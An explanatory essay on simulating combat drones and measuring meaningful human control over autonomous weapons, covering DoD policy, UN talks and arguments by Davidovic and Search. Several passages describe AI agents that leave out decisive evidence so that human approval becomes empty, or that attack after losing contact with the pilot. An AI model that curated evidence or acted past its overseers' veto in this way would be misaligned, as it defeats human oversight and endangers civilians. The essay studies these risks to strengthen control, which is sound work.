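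Some models are nearly impossible to validate. Over the test ranges, software warned F-35 pilots of simulated missiles because nobody could fire real ones at them. It could report a missile on the radar even when the real radar was on standby, and it perfectly tracked any missile it detected. DOT&E concluded that these warnings were very probably better than pilots would get in combat and sometimes biased the results in the F-35's favour. The office couldn't measure by how much without testing against live missiles. An air force could at least consider such a test with a combat drone, because nobody is aboard.

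### What simulators do better than test ranges

Despite these gaps, DOT&E found the JSE's mission results a more credible guide to the F-35's combat performance than results from the test ranges. The ranges couldn't provide enough modern enemy weapons or place them close enough together. The simulator could also send up to 22 cruise missiles, including supersonic ones, at the defending pilots.

The JSE's models weren't detailed enough to predict how a radar or jammer would perform once installed in a real F-35, so engineers had to check them against measurements from flight and ground tests. DOT&E concluded that the simulated trials would not have been credible without that information. For combat drones, this suggests measuring sensors, radio links and handling in real flight, then staging the large battle in a simulator that matches those measurements.

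Simulators also make repetition much easier. The Navy claims that the JSE lets pilots fly more sorties in a week than they could over test ranges in a year. In EIN Presswire's *13th Fighter Squadron integrates FENIX simulators into Valiant Shield 26* (2026), the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Widmer, said that crews using a different F-35 simulator face no limits on fuel, weapons or opponents, and can "reset the scenario and do it again".

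In 13 of the 20 range trials that combined attacks on air defences with attacks on other ground targets, the testers couldn't fly the planned groups of four identical F-35s because too few aircraft were working. The simulated aircraft in the JSE didn't break down, so the testers could keep to the plan there. This makes the experiment more controlled, but it leaves out a common problem in real operations. A fair trial of one pilot with four drones should include some missions in which only three take off.

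If a simulated drone attacks the wrong vehicle, engineers can restore the simulation to the moment before the attack and rerun it with one change, such as a clearer camera image or an earlier abort order. They need the same software and random numbers, and Lockheed's team found that even tiny differences between processors can matter. A pilot who has seen the mistake will remember it, but a second pilot can start from the same moment.

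Exact repetition is especially useful because a single failure can be stronger evidence than thousands of successes. If a manufacturer claims that its drone never fires after receiving an abort order, 3,000 clean runs are still consistent with an error rate of 0.1%, while one run in which it fires refutes the claim for the simulated drone. Engineers then have to check whether the real drone would do the same, because the cause could be an error in the simulation, such as showing the order as received when the radio had lost it.

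Testers can also search for failures by combining jamming, bad weather and conflicting orders. Because they choose these missions to be difficult, one wrongful attack in 50 doesn't imply a 2% error rate in normal use. The attack is still a good reason to keep the drone's weapons locked until engineers have found the cause.

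## What can simulations show about human control over lethal force?

A simulated drone can finish 300 missions without attacking the wrong vehicle while its pilot approves every proposal without reading it. Those missions are good evidence of the agent's accuracy, but they don't show that the pilot exercised any control. Many critics of autonomous weapons want meaningful human control, which means that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for the use of force. Researchers have to decide what counts as enough before they can measure it.

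### Two conditions for meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Several later researchers have built on this definition.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The system includes the pilot and the interface as well as the drone. If passengers board a vehicle that the pilot wanted to destroy, the attack should stop, because the pilot's reason for it no longer holds.

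A system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but someone then found that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To find out what a system responds to, researchers have to change the facts and see whether its behaviour changes with them.

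Tracing means that investigators can follow an outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for its effects. That person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to. If the pilot skipped that check, responsibility traces back to the omission. If no reasonable check would have revealed the fault, responsibility may trace to the designers.

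Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and such approval isn't enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone "in the loop" may influence only an unimportant part of the process, or lack the information or time to respond sensibly. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

### Measuring tracking and tracing

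Their paper contains no drone experiments, but a testbed could turn each condition into something measurable:

| Condition | What the researchers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | Run the same attack with a launcher and with a bus | How often the drone attacks each |
| Tracking the facts | Change only something irrelevant, such as the background | How often the decision changes, which it shouldn't |
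| Tracking human reasons | Change the pilot's order during the mission | How long the drone takes to change its behaviour, if it does |
| Tracing | Pause before the drone acts and ask the pilot what it will do next, and why | How often the pilot is right |
| Tracing | Plant a fault | Time from the first visible sign to an effective intervention |
| Tracing | Question the pilot, commander and designers about a planted failure | Whether any of them had the knowledge, authority and time to prevent it |

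The background test matters because a drone can score well at detecting unlawful targets without recognizing them. Suppose a drone attacks 95 of 100 launchers and 5 of 100 buses, but every launcher is on a dirt track and every bus is on a paved road. If the researchers swap the roads and the drone then attacks 90 of the buses, it is responding to the type of road.

A pilot's predictions of what the drone will do next also need to be compared with a baseline. If the drone attacks in nine cases out of ten, a pilot who always answers "it will attack" is right 90% of the time without understanding the drone. The cases useful for testing understanding are those where the drone does something unusual.

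The combat-drone experiments described so far measured parts of the two conditions, such as how often people corrected wrong labels, but none was designed to test both.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Designers must make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

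The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). It also sets no minimum time for a decision. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined.

Under the more specific testing rules, the military must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that trained operators can readily understand its interface. Simulations can help show both, but only to the extent that they have been validated.

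The directive also separates semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon that an operator can stop is "operator-supervised". Changing a drone from management by consent to management by exception could therefore move it into a different legal category. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights.

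This policy may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, raising concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or curtail human judgment.

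Congress has considered more detailed rules. Liang reports that a Senate committee's draft from June would require both a way to intervene in or end an attack and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would make tracing much easier. The draft would also require the Pentagon's test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

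The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that congressional auditors asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about their work. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole programme, but the finding matters because monitoring is how the military would find out that a simulator had mispredicted an agent's behaviour.

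### Where the UN talks stand

Countries discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members can adopt new rules only if all of them agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, countries in international forums have not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes the draft text of December 2025, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that attacks comply with international law.

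A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may be optional. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises news agency reports, says the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries rejected the word "negotiate". The United States had proposed five more years of work towards non-binding rules.

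Researchers can't look up how many seconds, or how much understanding, international law requires. A testbed can show what a given arrangement lets pilots do, but governments still have to decide whether that is enough.

### Thirty seconds to veto

Suppose a pilot is leading two drones when one reports a missile launcher beside a farm and announces that it will attack in 30 seconds unless the pilot vetoes the strike. The software lets the pilot intervene, but whether the pilot can exercise any judgment depends on several facts.

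Simulations can show how long a pilot needs to check a target properly. Suppose a drone messages the pilot before it attacks, then fires unless it receives a veto within 30 seconds. If the pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to notice the message, 18 to examine the target, and 2 to send the veto, the average total is 25 seconds, which is within the limit. But if the total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the pilot will be too late about 20% of the time. If two drones propose attacks at once, the pilot finishes checking the second target after 41 seconds, when the second drone has already fired.

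Extra time helps only if the pilot has something useful to examine. With live video, the pilot might see people climbing into the "launcher" and realize that it is a bus. A map symbol labeled "launcher, 92%" would not reveal the error, however long the pilot looked at it. The pilot also needs to know about the farmhouse and who may be inside, because an attack on a real launcher can still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

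The pilot's training and orders matter as well. A pilot who has seen this agent mistake farm vehicles for launchers knows what to look for. But if pilots must justify every veto to a commander and never have to justify staying silent, they have a reason to let doubtful attacks proceed. The veto also fails if the drone loses its radio link and still attacks on schedule, because a pilot who spots the mistake can't stop the attack.

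Researchers could measure the pilot's contribution by running simulations with the same planted errors, with and without the pilot's ability to intervene. If the drone makes 12 wrongful attacks when the pilot cannot intervene and 4 when the pilot can, the pilot prevented 8. If it makes 12 either way, the pilot prevented none. The test should include correct proposals too, since a pilot who vetoed everything would prevent all 12 wrongful attacks without exercising any judgment. It should also count every way of stopping an attack, because MAUVE's participants removed a target from the plan more often than they pressed the veto button.

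### Is the final approval empty?

The pilot in this example might still have no real control if software has already selected what the screen shows. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes this argument about agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She is concerned about data fusion, which combines video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture of the battlefield.

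Such an agent can decide which sensor to trust, when to collect more data and when to ask a person. It can also break a commander's goal into smaller goals, reorder them as events change, and use what it remembers to interpret new data. Davidovic argues that these abilities make the agent useful but also move the most important decisions away from people. In her view, human judgment must help explain why a particular target was hit, but if the agent chose the evidence, the target was hit mostly because of that choice.

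She compares the person who approves the attack to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

Davidovic considers three replies. People could exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent, but she thinks its changing goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything they intended. People could monitor the agent, but it makes so many decisions that they would need another agent to help. And a person could make the final decision, but that person would be reasoning only about the evidence the agent selected. She concludes that relying on final approval in these cases is "window-dressing" that distracts from better protections,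 such as limits that the language model doesn't interpret and new kinds of testing. She regards a ban as unrealistic.

The prosecutor example strongly supports the claim that approval can't correct for missing evidence. Approval may still be useful, because the same prosecutor may reject many weak cases whose files are complete. Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong proposals. In 12, the screen shows information that reveals the mistake, but in the other 8 the agent has left that information out. Even a perfect pilot can catch only 12. Davidovic offers no measurements of how often real agents leave out decisive facts, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with these agents.

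Earlier experiments support part of her argument. In the Florida Tech experiment, participants were least likely to find soldiers the agents had missed when the software also confirmed its own labels. This suggests that people look less for what software has missed when it handles more of the task. But in Mercado and colleagues' study, participants' approval was meaningful because they knew something the agent had not taken into account, such as the commander's intent.

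Neither study used a language model to combine battlefield data, so neither can settle the dispute. A direct test would have an agent omit a report of civilians from some of its summaries. One group of pilots would see only the summaries, another could also open the original reports, and a third would see only the reports. If pilots who could open the reports rarely did so under time pressure, they would miss almost as many omissions as pilots who saw only the summaries, and her argument would look much stronger.

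Davidovic's argument also applies less to some combat drones than to others. She accepts that human judgment can reduce the risks of simpler systems, such as software that recognises objects for a one-way attack drone. When an agent flies the aircraft and the pilot finds the target from raw video, the pilot still does most of the judging. This difference between systems may shrink, though, as she notes that a Pentagon agency has offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language. CSIS argues that software which fuses data and selects targets is part of an autonomous weapon. If CSIS is right, a realistic test has to start when the data comes in, not when the proposal reaches the pilot, because evidence may be lost in between.

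### Control through limits, training and rules

Others look for control before the attack begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an older version of this dispute. Roorda argued that proper NATO planning and targeting procedures can preserve meaningful human control. But O'Connell and Asaro insisted that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) proposes rules for commanding agents. Search is a US Air Force test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA prototype, the YFQ-42A. When the agent software first flew live in one of these aircraft, it only had to stay inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance.

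Search doesn't want operators to assume that every unexpected move is a fault, because one reason to use an agent is that it can find solutions people would miss. He proposes a manual for supervising agents, whatever aircraft they fly. It would classify risk by how hard each task is for the agent. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to an irregularly shaped area. Simulators would supply a "heatmap" of how reliable the agent is at each task under different conditions.

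This is a practical way to support tracing, since a pilot who knows where an agent tends to fail has a better chance of predicting what it will do. But the map needs a lot of data. A map of five tasks under four sets of conditions has 20 cells. To show that the error rate in each cell is no more than about 1%, engineers would need 300 runs per cell without a failure, or 6,000 in total. A simulator as fast as BVR Sim could finish 6,000 ten-minute runs in about ten hours, so engineers could repeat them after every software update. They would still have to show that the simulated conditions match combat, a problem Search recognises.

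He also wants the manual to account for how much attention the operator can spare. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy at full speed, he says, may be able to give a drone only one instruction every five minutes. If the pilot looks at the drone once every five minutes, the chance of looking during a 30-second veto period is 10%. If checking the target and sending the veto takes 20 seconds, the pilot has to look within the first 10 seconds, and the chance drops to about 3%. An alarm could get the pilot's attention sooner, but it would interrupt the chase. A rule could ban management by exception whenever the pilot is this busy.

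The experiments support limits that engineers can enforce, such as a weapon lock or a boundary the drone can't cross, because these work even when the pilot is distracted. They provide less support for relying on a plan made before take-off, since MAUVE's wrongful strikes followed plans that had become outdated.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training like Search's helps pilots tell a drone's clever but unexpected action from a fault. Researchers could plant both and compare pilots who had studied the manual with pilots who hadn't. A pilot who learned to welcome unexpected actions in general would let more faults through. That may be acceptable when a drone picks an odd patrol route, but an unexpected attack should stop until someone has checked it.

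Search and Davidovic disagree less than they first seem to. Search expects agents eventually to fly whole missions, except for selecting targets and using weapons. His rules could therefore give a pilot good control over the flying without answering Davidovic's objection, because the pilot might still select the target using information that another agent had assembled.

### Which questions simulation can answer

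Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions as reasons for wanting human judgment in an attack. Simulation can help most with safety. Researchers can use it to compare how many wrongful attacks happen under different arrangements for human control, although participants know that nobody will die.

Simulations can also provide some of the evidence needed to assign responsibility for an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A simulation can show whether a typical pilot would have known that the target was a bus and had time to stop the attack. A court would still have to decide whether a particular pilot, commander or engineer was guilty.

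Some people object on grounds of dignity to letting a machine decide whether a person dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would. Showing in simulation that an agent makes half as many mistakes gives them no reason to change their minds, but someone who cares only about saving lives could reasonably conclude from the same result that the agent should decide.

Moral choices also affect results that look purely empirical. Suppose management by consent leads to 2 wrongful attacks and lets 10 launchers escape, while management by exception leads to 5 wrongful attacks and lets 4 escape. A simulation can produce those numbers, but deciding whether stopping 6 more launchers justifies 3 more wrongful attacks takes a moral judgment.

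Researchers need a legal judgment even to count the errors. A bus full of civilians is an easy case, but a real launcher parked beside an occupied farmhouse is harder, because the law requires someone to weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. If three military lawyers disagree about that attack, researchers can report how often pilots approved it, but they can't mark those approvals as right or wrong.
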